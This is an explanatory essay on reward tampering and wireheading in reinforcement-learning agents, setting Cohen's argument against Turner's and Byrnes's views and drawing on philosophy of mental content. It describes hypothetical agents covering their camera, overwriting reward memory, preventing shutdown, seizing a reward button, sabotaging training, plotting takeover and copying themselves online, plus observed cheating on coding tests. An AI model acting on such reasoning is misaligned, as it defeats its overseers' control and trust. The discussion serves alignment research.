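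An agent with no camera in its model can still form one kind of signal hypothesis, that reward equals the digits in the picture, because it predicts its own pictures. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. This event is very simple to describe in terms of the AI's inputs, so the AI could take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever it happens. The idea is absurd in terms of physics, where the event takes a complicated description. A model built around the agent's inputs therefore allows a short description of the picture, even if the memory chip needs a long one.

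An agent with only a viewpoint in its model could also tamper with its camera while holding the world-state hypothesis. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) suggested in reply to a reader that such an agent might see camera-hacking as a way of editing reality. Suppose a sheet of paper showing 0.9 covers the lens. The agent concludes that the box now displays 0.9, and it receives a matching reward. It has reason to leave the paper there, because as far as it can tell the world has improved. This can happen even if the signal is hard to find in the world model, since the mistake is in the bridge rule.

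Copies of the agent cause a different problem. Suppose $K$ servers run the same program and receive the same pictures from one camera, but each stores its reward in its own memory cell. The pictures don't reveal which server the agent is on, so a hypothesis about one particular cell needs another $\log_2 K$ bits, while a hypothesis about the box needs none. The $K$ cell hypotheses together have the same weight as before, but interfering with one server has only a one-in-$K$ chance of affecting the agent's own reward.

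In the earlier example, the signal hypothesis had a probability of about 3%, which made a test worth about 3,000 units of reward. With 1,024 copies, a test on a single cell would be worth about 3 units, still more than the one unit the agent gives up to run it. With a million copies, it would be worth 0.003 units, and the agent wouldn't run it. The agent can avoid this loss of value by covering the shared lens, which changes the reward of every copy at once, or by running a command that acts on whichever machine it is on.

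The length of the bridge rule also doesn't cancel out when two hypotheses place the agent in different worlds. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an argument of this kind, which it credits to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. As Kosoy retells it, intelligent beings in a universe with simple physics might want to influence ours. They simulate one of our AIs and write its inputs somewhere very easy to describe in their physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. Their bridge rule is then shorter than the one for a camera on Earth. If it is 100 bits shorter, the AI considers the simulation $2^{100}$ times more likely than the ordinary world, other things being equal. The simulators can then make the AI expect whatever they like until a prediction fails, and by then the AI may have done something irreversible.

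This is in effect a signal hypothesis whose channel runs through another universe, because the AI's inputs, including its reward, depend on whoever runs the simulation. The argument is about an idealized learner with the Solomonoff prior, but it shows that a difference in the length of bridge rules can outweigh everything else in the comparison. The bridge rules therefore cancel out only when both hypotheses use the same one.

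### Finding an agent by what it computes

Soares calls the general problem *naturalized induction*, which is how an agent should learn about a world that contains it and computes it. One of the open questions he lists is what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm. Kosoy and Appel propose an answer that does without bridge rules. In their framework, a hypothesis describes the physical universe, the outputs of computer programs, and how the two are related. An operation called the *bridge transform* then works out which programs the universe is running. For a program that outputs either 0 or 1, it amounts to this:

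1. Suppose that the program outputs 0, and work out how likely each possible state of the physical world would be.
2. Suppose that it outputs 1, and do the same.
3. Compare the results. If they are identical, nothing shows that the universe runs the program. If they have no possible state in common, the universe runs it. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap is the highest probability that the universe does not run it.

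Suppose that, under some hypothesis, a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for the lit state and 0.1 for the unlit state, or 0.3 in all, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. The method works only if the agent treats the program's output as uncertain. If it already knew the answer, as with 2 + 2, there would be no second case to compare.

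The agent can find itself without an address by applying the transform to its own source code. In Kosoy's example, it checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the case where its program, given a red room as input, decides to raise the left arm with the case where the program decides to raise the right arm. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world contains this program receiving that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

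The transform doesn't count copies either, so the extra $\log_2 K$ bits for choosing among identical copies are no longer needed. Kosoy leaves copies uncounted because they have no clear definition. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is hard to say whether a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors is one copy or two.

Removing the bridge rule shortens both reward hypotheses by the same amount, so it doesn't favor either one. Kosoy and Appel also assume that the agent already has a goal, which is a function that scores which computations the universe runs and what they output. The goal refers to the agent's own source code if the agent cares only about its own experiences, and to simulations of the physics of diamonds if it wants diamonds. The framework can express both goals, but it doesn't predict which one an agent would infer from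 its rewards.

Under this theory, agents can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so they must regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy considers the conflict between this and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

### The chain of candidate signals

A signal hypothesis could point to any stage of the reward channel, and on Hear This Idea, Cohen speaks of a class of such hypotheses. In the magic box example, the first two stages after the display are the camera's image and the digits on the wire. A memory cell then stores the digits, the program copies them to a log, and the training software later reads the log to calculate how much to change the agent's internal numbers, or weights.

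The value used to update the weights can differ from the score in the log. Training software often subtracts the average score of a batch first, so an answer with a logged score of 0.8 counts as −0.1 if the average was 0.9. A hypothesis about this value has to include the subtraction, and only an agent that knew something about its training software would be likely to consider it.

The boundary between world and signal is also less sharp than in the magic box example. For the robot that collects soda cans, a pressure plate in the bin could count as part of the bin or as the first part of the reward device.

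If the signal hypothesis is really five or more hypotheses, it might seem that each gets too little of the prior to matter. Under the Solomonoff prior, additional candidates don't take anything from the others. But suppose that an agent does divide a fixed share. It gives the display 95% and each of the five later stages 1%. For simplicity, also suppose that the update uses the logged score unchanged and that the agent can see the value it uses. With a million rewards to come and a possible gain of 0.1 on each, the tests are worth the following amounts:

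| Interference | Stages whose hypotheses predict a changed reward | Combined probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper over the lens | Image, wire, cell, log, update | 5% | 5,000 |
| False digits on the wire | Wire, cell, log, update | 4% | 4,000 |
| Overwriting the memory cell | Cell, log, update | 3% | 3,000 |
| Editing the log | Log, update | 2% | 2,000 |
| Changing the value in the update | Update | 1% | 1,000 |

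Dividing the share among five hypotheses does not make the paper test less useful. A false number in the image passes through every later stage, so all five hypotheses predict that the reward will change, and their probabilities add up. Fewer hypotheses predict a change in tests further along the chain, but even the last test is worth a thousand times the one unit the agent gives up to run it. Splitting a share five ways amounts to adding about 2.3 bits to each hypothesis, which is small next to the 17 bits this agent would tolerate. The division would matter only if the signal hypothesis were already close to that limit.

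Agents that settle on different stages of the reward signal would tamper with different parts of the machine, but each would have a reason to keep people from interfering. Cohen's interviewer asked why an agent capable of defending its camera against comets wouldn't simply alter its own code. Cohen answered that if the agent believes reward depends on what the camera sees, rewriting the code would not increase that reward. If it believes reward depends on a memory cell, it has a reason to set the cell to its maximum, but it also expects people to notice and shut the machine down, so it would have to prevent that too. An agent that is already almost certain of high reward also has a reason not to test the later stages, because opening up its own computer could break something.

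## The case that reward shapes behaviour without becoming a goal

Comparing reward hypotheses makes sense only for an agent that wants reward and has to work out where it comes from. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the assumption that trained agents want reward. Turner argues that reward is a quantity in a training rule that makes some behaviour more likely and some less likely, and that nothing in the rule makes the agent want reward itself.

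Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For someone eating pizza, that would mean taking the reward in the brain and skipping the pizza. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner expects that reward won't be the main motive of agents trained by reinforcement learning with neural networks, though they may come to care about it a little, as some people do. He also thinks a reward function shouldn't be read as a statement of how good each outcome is. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward".

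In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. A *policy gradient* method makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. A *model-free* method learns without predicting what its actions will lead to, while a *model-based* method uses such predictions to choose actions or to practice. Turner names two model-free methods, REINFORCE and PPO. AI companies have used PPO to train language models.

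### One update, with numbers

Suppose a robot can approach whatever is in front of it or stay where it is. A person presses a button, worth a reward of 1, when the robot approaches a piece of trash. The robot's policy uses two features. The first, $x_T$, is 1 if the camera picture contains trash, and the second, $x_B$, is 1 if the robot predicts that approaching will get the button pressed. Otherwise they are 0. Each feature has a weight, and the probability of approaching is

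$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_T x_T + w_B x_B)}}$$

Both weights start at 0, so the robot approaches half the time whatever it sees. After it has approached something and earned a reward $r$, REINFORCE changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha \, r \, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_i} = \alpha \, r \, (1-p) \, x_i$$

The derivative measures how much a small increase in the weight would have raised the log probability of what the robot just did. The learning rate, $\alpha$, sets the size of the steps and is 0.4 here.

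The robot sees trash, approaches it without predicting anything about the button, and earns a reward of 1. The weight on trash rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.2. The weight on the button prediction stays the same, because 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 × 0 is 0. The next time the robot sees trash, it will have a 55% chance of approaching it. A reward of 3 would have raised this chance to 65%, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 45%.

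The policy receives only the two features as input, not $r$. The training program uses $r$ to decide how far to move the weights. Textbook diagrams show the agent receiving reward because they count the learning algorithm as part of the agent. If the button were removed after training, the policy would approach trash as before.

But if the robot was also predicting a button press when it approached the trash, both weights rise by 0.2. Later, with no trash in view, the robot has a 55% probability of approaching something if it expects that doing so will get the button pressed. Turner describes the same process in people. Someone who goes for pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be strengthens the habit of acting on such thoughts, while someone thinking about friends and the way to the shop mostly strengthens other habits.

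Turner considers why an agent wouldn't think about reward from the start, and responds by asking why a robot that puts trash away in a blue room wouldn't think about blue walls. The comparison shows that the update doesn't single out features related to reward. But a blue-wall feature or a prediction of reward would gain the same 0.2 as the trash feature if it were active on every attempt.

An inactive feature is also less permanently excluded in a large network than the two-weight policy suggests. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he withdrew this claim in November 2022 as untrue in general. An update makes an action more likely in a certain kind of situation, and in a deep network it can do this partly by building new features. This is how an image classifier that starts with random weights comes to detect edges and faces. The arithmetic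 therefore proves that a policy can learn from reward without representing it, but doesn't settle whether a policy will come to represent it anyway.

### Why an agent might leave the button alone

Suppose the trash robot later learns how the button works. If it presses the button, training will make it more likely to press again. Turner asks why it would want that, since its past rewards strengthened choices about trash. A robot that wants trash put away can foresee that pressing would make it care about the button and that less trash would then get put away, so it decides not to press. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values, so a robot that guards its button doesn't necessarily want reward.

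This argument goes beyond the essay's stated scope because it requires a robot with foresight, which the REINFORCE robot lacks. A robot that can predict how an update would change it has a model of itself and its surroundings, so it could predict the reward from pressing the button just as well. Whether it refuses to press then depends on how it ranks those outcomes, which the policy gradient rule alone doesn't determine.

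An agent could also press the button by accident before it understands what the button does. In the arithmetic above, if a press gave a reward of 10 and the robot began with a 50% chance of pressing, a single press would raise that chance to 88%. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model the effects of pressing it, for the same reason parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

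Convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the best policy for their reward function, even if that policy tampers with the reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't show that real agents will learn to tamper. He also rejects the inference that agents must want high reward because training selects for it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people whose overriding aim is to do so.

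Cohen said on Hear This Idea that the mismatch arose because evolution is slow and crude. Evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks before sperm banks existed. A training program with a learned world model can generate imaginary cases and prepare a policy for them in advance. Turner is right that the inference from selection is invalid. Cohen argues that its conclusion will be true more often as algorithms improve, but this argument depends on a world model, which model-free methods don't use.

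### Planners that search for reward

Turner concedes that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would maximize reward, because it is defined to do so. He considers this irrelevant in practice, since he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit. Critics answer that some practical systems also plan for reward.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, chooses a move by searching possible continuations. It uses a neural network to estimate how good each position is, and it scores a finished game as a win, a draw or a loss. With enough search, the results of finished games outweigh the network's mistakes, so the program will give up a piece if losing it leads to a win. It therefore seems to pursue reward itself rather than a stand-in such as captured pieces. A defender of Turner's view can reply that the search usually stops long before the game ends, so most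 of the program's judgment comes from the network's estimates, which past rewards shaped much as they shaped the robot's weights.

Even if AlphaZero searches for high reward, as critics argue, it has no reason to tamper with anything. Its designers gave it the rules of the game as its world model, and those rules don't include the computer it runs on. An agent can therefore search for high reward while treating reward as a fact about the game.

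Dreamer, another program from DeepMind researchers, is a harder case for Turner because it learns its world model from experience. The model predicts what will happen and how much reward will follow, and the program trains its policy on these imagined sequences of events. The part that predicts reward works as a reward hypothesis. If it bases its predictions on where the trash is, it will predict no reward for imagined tampering. If it bases them on the button, it will predict reward for tampering, and the policy can learn to tamper even if the agent has never been able to reach the button.

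Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. REINFORCE trains a network with no inputs until it pulls the left lever, and then someone swaps the rewards. The network will keep pulling the left lever unless training resumes. But a model-free method can also produce a policy that learns about reward as it acts.

If the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, and someone often swaps the payoffs during training, it learns to change levers after a few failures. It keeps doing so after its weights stop changing. Turner's scope note limits only the training method, not what that method can train.

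### Foresight and the reward process

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, separated two issues that these disputes often merge. One is whether the agent plans ahead. The other is whether it treats the process that produces its reward as fixed or as a part of the environment that it can change. He made this distinction in the discussion of *Physics of RL* (2026), an online post about when training produces reasoning about reward.

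Byrnes took his examples from an imaginary health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. All four combinations are possible, and in his examples all four go badly:

| | Reward process is part of the environment | Reward process is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Plots to take over, sets its own reward as high as possible and defends its processors | Plots to take over and forces the user to exercise forever |
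| Doesn't plan ahead | Happens to tamper with its reward a little, and training strengthens the habit until it is reliable | Happens to exploit the formula a little, and training strengthens the habit until it threatens the user into exercising |

Cohen's argument is about the top left cell. Turner denies that training will usually produce an agent whose main aim is the reward signal, which casts doubt on both cells on the left. He accepts, though, that an early accident with the button could lead to the lower one. His essay gives no reason to doubt the cells on the right. An agent there could seriously harm its user without ever tampering with its reward, because heart rate, sleep and steps are only a rough guide to health.

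An agent that has a reward hypothesis and treats the process as fixed in effect holds a world-state hypothesis. The agents in the bottom row may have no hypothesis. An observer would see much the same behavior from both kinds of agent, at least until something changed that only a planner could take into account.

### Cohen's reply

The interviewer on Hear This Idea asked Cohen to respond to Turner's essay. Cohen returned to his example of an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games, which must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. He suggested dropping the word "reward" and asking which observation the agent treats this way. In a Mario game, it could be the score on the screen. For a chatbot, it could be hearing the user say that an answer was perfect. Even if the chatbot never considered any other source of reward, it could interfere with what its microphone picks up.

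Cohen also doubts that a machine could be far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to. The network with a memory in the lever example supports his view, since it does well by tracking its rewards. The trash robot doesn't support it, but the robot has only one task, and Cohen accepts that training could produce a good policy for a narrow task without any reasoning about how to maximize reward.

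The reply is weaker for agents that learn about new tasks in some other way. A language model usually finds out what to do by reading a request, and it may see no reward while it works. It could interfere with the request, which it also observes, but an agent that wants to do what the user asked gains nothing by rewriting the request. Rewriting would help only if the agent wanted a record of satisfied requests, whatever those requests were.

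De Font Reaulx, in a philosophical account of reward in minds like ours, proposes that reward signals provide evidence about an underlying quantity of value, and that the mind tries to achieve this value rather than the signals themselves. On this account, tampering spoils the evidence. If paper covers the lens and the agent receives 0.9, it can conclude that the number is no longer evidence about the world, just as a thermometer reading is not evidence of the room's temperature when you hold a match to the thermometer.

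Cohen's agent can't dismiss the result in this way, because its hypotheses are about what determines the number it is trying to maximize, and that number was 0.9. The test with the paper turns an agent toward the signal only if the agent was already trying to maximize the number, so an agent that was using the number to learn about something else can keep its original aim. Cohen's argument is about agents that try to maximize the number, and Turner's main claim is that training won't usually produce them.

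### When the disagreement is only about words

Some of the dispute is about wording. A chess program that believes reward comes from winning can also be described as one that just wants to win. Cohen prefers to speak of belief because this makes an assumption visible. To be fully convinced that reward comes from winning, the program needs an enormous inductive bias toward that explanation, and anyone who expects such a program should be able to say where the bias comes from.

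Turner can answer by pointing to the update rule. If only the trash feature was active when rewards came, only the trash weight grew, and the robot never considered another explanation for the rewards. This is a good answer for a robot with one task and a fixed policy. It is less convincing for an agent that has learned to revise its aims from experience, because training has rewarded it for being open-minded about what it should be doing.

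Cohen and Turner make different predictions about a capable agent that can try the button once, easily and safely. Cohen expects it to press, because pressing would teach it something useful about its reward. Turner expects it to refuse if pressing would change its values. If its weights are frozen, pressing can't change its values, and a robot that only wants trash put away would have no strong reason to press or to refuse. In that case, a clearer test based on Turner's definition is to make the agent choose between pressing the button for a reward and putting a piece of trash in the bin for no reward.

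Turner has described the paper by Cohen and colleagues as a very strong version of the view that policies will maximize reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. That description is only partly fair, since the paper's conclusion depends on its six assumptions. But the agents it considers do choose actions to maximize reward, and Turner objects that a trained network need not do so.

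### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were often passing coding tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program that was supposed to compute them. People asked Turner whether this "reward hacking" refuted his essay. He answered in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that the phrase covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner says nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

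Turner did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if this happened early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet know what reward was. That assumption fails for language models, because before reinforcement learning they learn to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about reward and AI systems that pursue it. In the robot example, the button feature could be active from the first update. His original essay had said that he had not yet analyzed this case.

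He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. He also thinks models may imitate the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI in their training data, and that developers could easily make a language model prioritize reward if they tried.

Turner keeps three claims:

- Reward is not an agent's goal by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.
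- Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal.

Only the last is a forecast, and he supports it by citing an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude hardly ever altered its own reward function. He says the other two would hold even if someone did train a reward optimizer. That is correct, but it also means that they are little evidence of how likely one is.

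To make the forecast testable, he published two predictions with criteria. The first fails if a published result shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
2. The behavior came from standard training, and not from instructions to maximize reward or from examples of doing so.
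3. The system tries to influence the signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction fails only if the first fails and there is also evidence that the model wasn't imitating stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by replicating the result in a model that had read nothing about AI, showing that it persists after they reliably remove that stereotype, or tracing it to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

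These criteria are hard to meet. A model that took the reward without the task in 60% of cases would not refute the first prediction, though its developers would have good reason to worry. Turner also grants that observers can't yet reliably tell why a model acted as it did. A model that writes about wanting high reward may mean only that it wants to do well, or may want reward as a means to something else.

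One reader of Turner's 2025 post asked what practical difference the distinction makes, since a system that games its specification and one that pursues the reward signal behave alike unless they can overwrite the signal directly. Another replied that it matters for strategy, because developers who knew that a model would pursue the signal would put more effort into protecting the reward function and less into making sure the model had learned the right goal.

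It can also be hard to say what counts as intervening in reward. Readers discussed an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster but changed the timer so that it reported zero. One of them classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would mean the AI interfered with the evidence and left the function alone. Putting a sheet of paper in front of the magic box's camera also interferes only with the evidence, yet it is Cohen's standard example of an agent intervening in its own reward. Turner's third condition could count both as deceiving the process that assigns reward, so judges would have to settle such cases before they could say whether his prediction had failed.

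## The case that learned values attach to things in the world

An agent that plans ahead needs some way to judge the outcomes it imagines. If Turner is right that reward need not become the agent's goal, it must value something else. One answer is that it will value whatever it noticed before its rewards arrived. The robot that collects soda cans would then mostly value cans and bins, because it deals with them all day and never sees the memory cell that stores its reward. This would give the world-state hypothesis an advantage based on what the agent perceives and the order in which it learns things, rather than on description length.

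### How value moves back from the reward

*Credit assignment* is the job of working out which earlier events deserve credit for a reward. One common method, *temporal-difference learning*, keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each state and corrects it using the estimate for the next state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it computes an error,

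$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of that error to $V(s)$, its estimate for the state it just left. The discount factor, $\gamma$, makes later rewards count for less. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses a version of this formula for actions to show how credit passes back along the sequence that led to a reward.

Suppose the can robot goes through three states. It sees a can, then the can is in the bin, and then a lamp on the bin lights up because the sensor has sent its pulse. A reward of 1 follows the lamp. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 1, and let every estimate start at 0. Each cell of the table gives the old estimate, the change and the new estimate.

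| Round | Can in view | Can in bin | Lamp lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.125 = 0.125 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 + 0.1875 = 0.3125 | 0.5 + 0.1875 = 0.6875 | 0.875 + 0.0625 = 0.9375 |

In the first round only the lamp gains value, because only the lamp comes right before the reward. In the second, the can in the bin gains 0.25, half the value of the lamp it leads to, which is already worth 0.5. The sight of a can starts to gain value in the third round. After ten rounds the estimates are about 0.95 for the sight of a can, 0.99 for the can in the bin and 1 for the lamp.

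The robot learns to attach value to the earliest cue that reliably predicts reward. If only one corridor in twenty has a can, an empty corridor is worth about 0.05. Once the robot has learned this, its estimate jumps by about 0.95 when a can comes into view and barely changes when the reward arrives.

So an agent can come to value the sight of a can even though it has never received a reward at that moment. But the lamp, which is part of the reward device, keeps its value too. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lamp would end up with the highest value, 1, compared with 0.9 for the can in the bin and 0.81 for the can in view. Temporal-difference learning alone therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer cans to signals.

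### Credit goes to concepts the agent already has

Steven Byrnes suggests what might keep an agent from learning to value the reward signal itself, and he thinks the human brain works in roughly this way. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers an agent that learns a world model and plans with it. The agent can't look up its reward function, so it has to learn from the rewards it happens to get. Byrnes pictures it as a planner with desires, plus a little demon that edits them. Whenever a reward differs from what the planner expected, the demon adjusts how desirable the planner finds whatever it was thinking about. The demon represents the learning algorithm, and it follows crude rules because it understands nothing about the world.

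In this picture, every desire is about some concept in the world model. A robot with no concept of memory cells can't want one to hold a high number. The robot might later learn about its hardware, and Byrnes lists three considerations that bear on whether it would then start to want the reward signal (*wireheading*).

The first is timing. If credit goes mainly to things the agent noticed slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal gets little credit because it comes slightly too late. This protects against the memory cell but not against the lamp.

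Byrnes calls the second "Finders Keepers". A child learns early that candy predicts a certain pleasure, and may learn much later that certain neural signals predict it too. By then candy already predicts the pleasure well, so there is no prediction error left to correct, and the neural signals gain no appeal. Psychologists who study conditioning call this *blocking*.

What the robot values depends heavily on which things it learns about first. Suppose it predicts reward by adding up a weight for each thing present, and the weight on "can in bin" has already reached 1. The robot then learns that its memory cell also changes whenever a can goes in. The prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the weight on the cell stays at 0, and the robot predicts no reward from altering the cell without a can. If it had known about both from the start, the two weights would have risen together and stopped at 0.5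 each. The robot would then predict half as much reward from altering the cell as from collecting a can, and might choose to alter the cell if that took much less effort.

Finders Keepers therefore supports values about the world only for an agent that learns about cans before it learns about reward. Language models learn about both from text before any reinforcement learning begins, which is partly why Turner revised his estimate. Even an agent that learns about cans first starts to put weight on the cell the first time something changes the cell while no can is present. The robot then receives a reward of 1 when it expected 0, and with a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on the cell immediately rises to 0.5.

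Byrnes's third consideration may point toward the reward signal. When a simple function of sensory input predicts reward as well as an abstract concept does, credit assignment may favor the simple function. For example, a lit lamp is a simpler pattern in a camera image than a can in a bin. Overall, Byrnes expects a weak drive toward wireheading. The agent would like more reward, other things being equal, but would also care about much else.

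### A button the agent can see

The same account predicts that some agents will value part of the reward device. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an AI that gets its reward when a person presses a button on the wall, which the AI sees on video. Each press is striking and comes right before the reward, so credit assignment easily links it to the reward, and the AI ends up wanting people to press the button. A few presses should be enough, but the AI has to experience them, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. Byrnes considers this a terrible way to train an AI, since one that became powerful enough would take the button for itself.

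Byrnes also considers hiding the button. The AI sends an email, and its operators pause the AI, read the email and score it. When they restart the AI, the reward arrives with no warning. From the AI's point of view, nothing happened between sending the email and the reward, so sending a good email becomes satisfying in itself. Byrnes doesn't think this would be safe either, and expects the AI would still want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

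The two versions have the same reward function and differ only in what the AI sees. If Byrnes is right, the AI learns to value the most noticeable event that reliably comes just before the reward, whether or not that event is part of the reward device. Cohen's agent with the magic box is a harder case. When it sees a high number, "the box displays a high number" and "my picture contains a high number" become true for it at the same moment, so timing can't determine which one it learns to value. That depends on what the agent's concept of the number refers to.

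An agent with world-directed values may still interfere with its training. Byrnes expects his planner, by default, to sabotage the demon as soon as it can, because the demon might edit out the planner's values.

### The fly and the pattern on the retina

Philosophers have worked on a similar question for decades, and Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from their work. When a frog sees a fly, light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern sets off a signal in its brain. We would normally say the signal represents something out in front of the frog, but the pattern on the retina causes it just as reliably. The *problem of distal content* is to explain why a perceptual state represents the distant object and not some nearer link in the same causal chain.

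Appealing to evolution doesn't solve this problem. On one popular theory, if a mechanism has the function of responding to something, the brain states it produces represent that thing. But as Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, a mechanism in a toad's brain that has the function of responding to worms also has the function of responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. Worms and patterns occurred together throughout the toad's evolution, as cans and pulses did throughout the robot's training.

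Fred Dretske proposed a solution in 1986. He began with ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them down to mud that contains little oxygen. The magnets could be indicating low oxygen or just magnetic north, and Dretske thought nothing about so simple a creature settles which. An animal that can detect the same object in several ways is different. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can recognize a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one produces the same brain state. The state can't be about the image in particular, since the sound produces it too, and both come from the snake.

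A critic can say that the rat's state represents "snake image or snake sound" rather than a snake. Dretske answered that some animals keep learning new cues. If the rat learns to recognize the snake's smell, the list of cues grows while the state goes on tracking snakes, so the state can't represent any fixed list of cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports disagreement over whether this works, and adds that the answer seems to exclude innate perception, which needs no learning.

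Karen Neander relied on an asymmetry in information. A worm-shaped pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the pattern, so the toad represents the worm. Peter Schulte objected that this rule can pick out something too remote. If an insect turned red when it ate potassium, and toads evolved to catch red ones because they needed potassium, the color would carry information about the potassium. On Neander's rule, the toad would then see potassium, which is hidden inside the insect.

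Schulte's own solution uses *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive a stable feature of an object while the input from it changes. A tennis ball flying toward you seems to stay the same size although its image on your retina grows. Many different images produce the same perception of size, so no single image is a good candidate for what you perceive. Schulte adds that the perception represents the most natural of its possible causes, meaning the one least like a list of alternatives. If several are equally natural, it represents the nearest.

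Garson replies that constancy is just one way of having many routes to the same object, and that Schulte's preference for natural causes is an arbitrary addition. Schulte (2022) defends his solution against these criticisms in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*. The problem remains open. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that even recent information-based theories place what a state represents at the wrong distance.

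### Many routes that end in one number

Dretske's argument partly applies to reward. The can robot could have two detectors, a pressure plate in the bin and a camera above it, with only one of them working on some days. The hypothesis that reward depends on the plate would then predict the rewards poorly. If it gives each reward that came through the camera a probability of 0.1, ten of these rewards lower its odds against the world-state hypothesis by a factor of ten billion. The hypothesis "plate or camera" fits every reward, but it takes more bits to describe, and it fails when the designers add a third detector.

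However, both detectors write to the same memory cell. "Reward is the number in the cell" fits every reward, and it stays equally short however many detectors there are. In the kangaroo rat, the routes meet in the brain state whose meaning is in question, so it isn't natural to say that the state represents the place where they meet. In the robot, they meet in a separate object, which the robot could learn about and change. Having several routes therefore counts against signal hypotheses about the early stages of the channel, but not against signal hypotheses about the stages every route shares.

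Constancy has the same limit. It rules out any single image of a can as the target, because the images vary while the can stays the same. It doesn't rule out the number in the cell, which doesn't vary in this way and is a single cause rather than a list of causes. If "a can is in the bin" and "the cell holds a 1" are equally natural, Schulte's preference for the nearest cause would even select the cell. This is no objection to his theory, though, because he meant his conditions to apply only to perception.

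Constancy does help explain why an agent would have a concept of a can, and Byrnes's account requires that concept. A world model that predicts well has to treat thousands of different pictures as views of one object. But the same ability lets an agent form concepts of cameras and computers, which are physical objects too. A solution to the problem of distal content would explain how an agent can think about the world outside its senses, and an agent needs that ability both to collect cans and to plan an attack on its reward device.

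Ruth Millikan, another philosopher of mind, holds that what a signal represents depends on what its user needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts her point, images on the retina don't feed a frog. The part of the brain that controls the tongue helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food in front of them, so the frog's brain signal represents food. Applied to machines, this argument can count against the world-state hypothesis, because training updates a policy according to the number that reaches the algorithm. Someone could reply that designers keep the robots that collect cans and scrap the rest, so cans matter for survival too. There are then two kinds of selection, with training favoring the number and designers favoring the cans.

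Butlin makes a related argument that systems trained by reinforcement learning have goals. In his view, a system needs the right kind of history to have a goal. A reinforcement learner keeps taking certain actions because of what they led to before, whereas a network trained to copy those actions from labeled examples never learned from their consequences. He therefore counts only the reinforcement learner as an agent, even if the two behave identically. Its history can also give it a standard of success, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood.

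Butlin describes reinforcement learning as repeating the actions that contribute to cumulative reward, which suggests that the goal is reward. But every action that put a 1 in the cell had also put a can in the bin, so either effect explains the robot's habits equally well. Also, something can persist because of an effect that isn't its function. In an example Butlin cites, a gas leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. A theory that infers goals from past effects could justify calling cans the robot's true goal. It wouldn't predict what the robot will do when it can change the cell without a can, because that depends on how the robot makes its choices.

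### What people value

People are the best available evidence about advanced agents that learn from reward, and most people don't devote their lives to spreading their genes or to stimulating their own reward circuits. The comparison involving genes is separate from the one involving reward circuits, and Cohen's reply works much better against one than the other.

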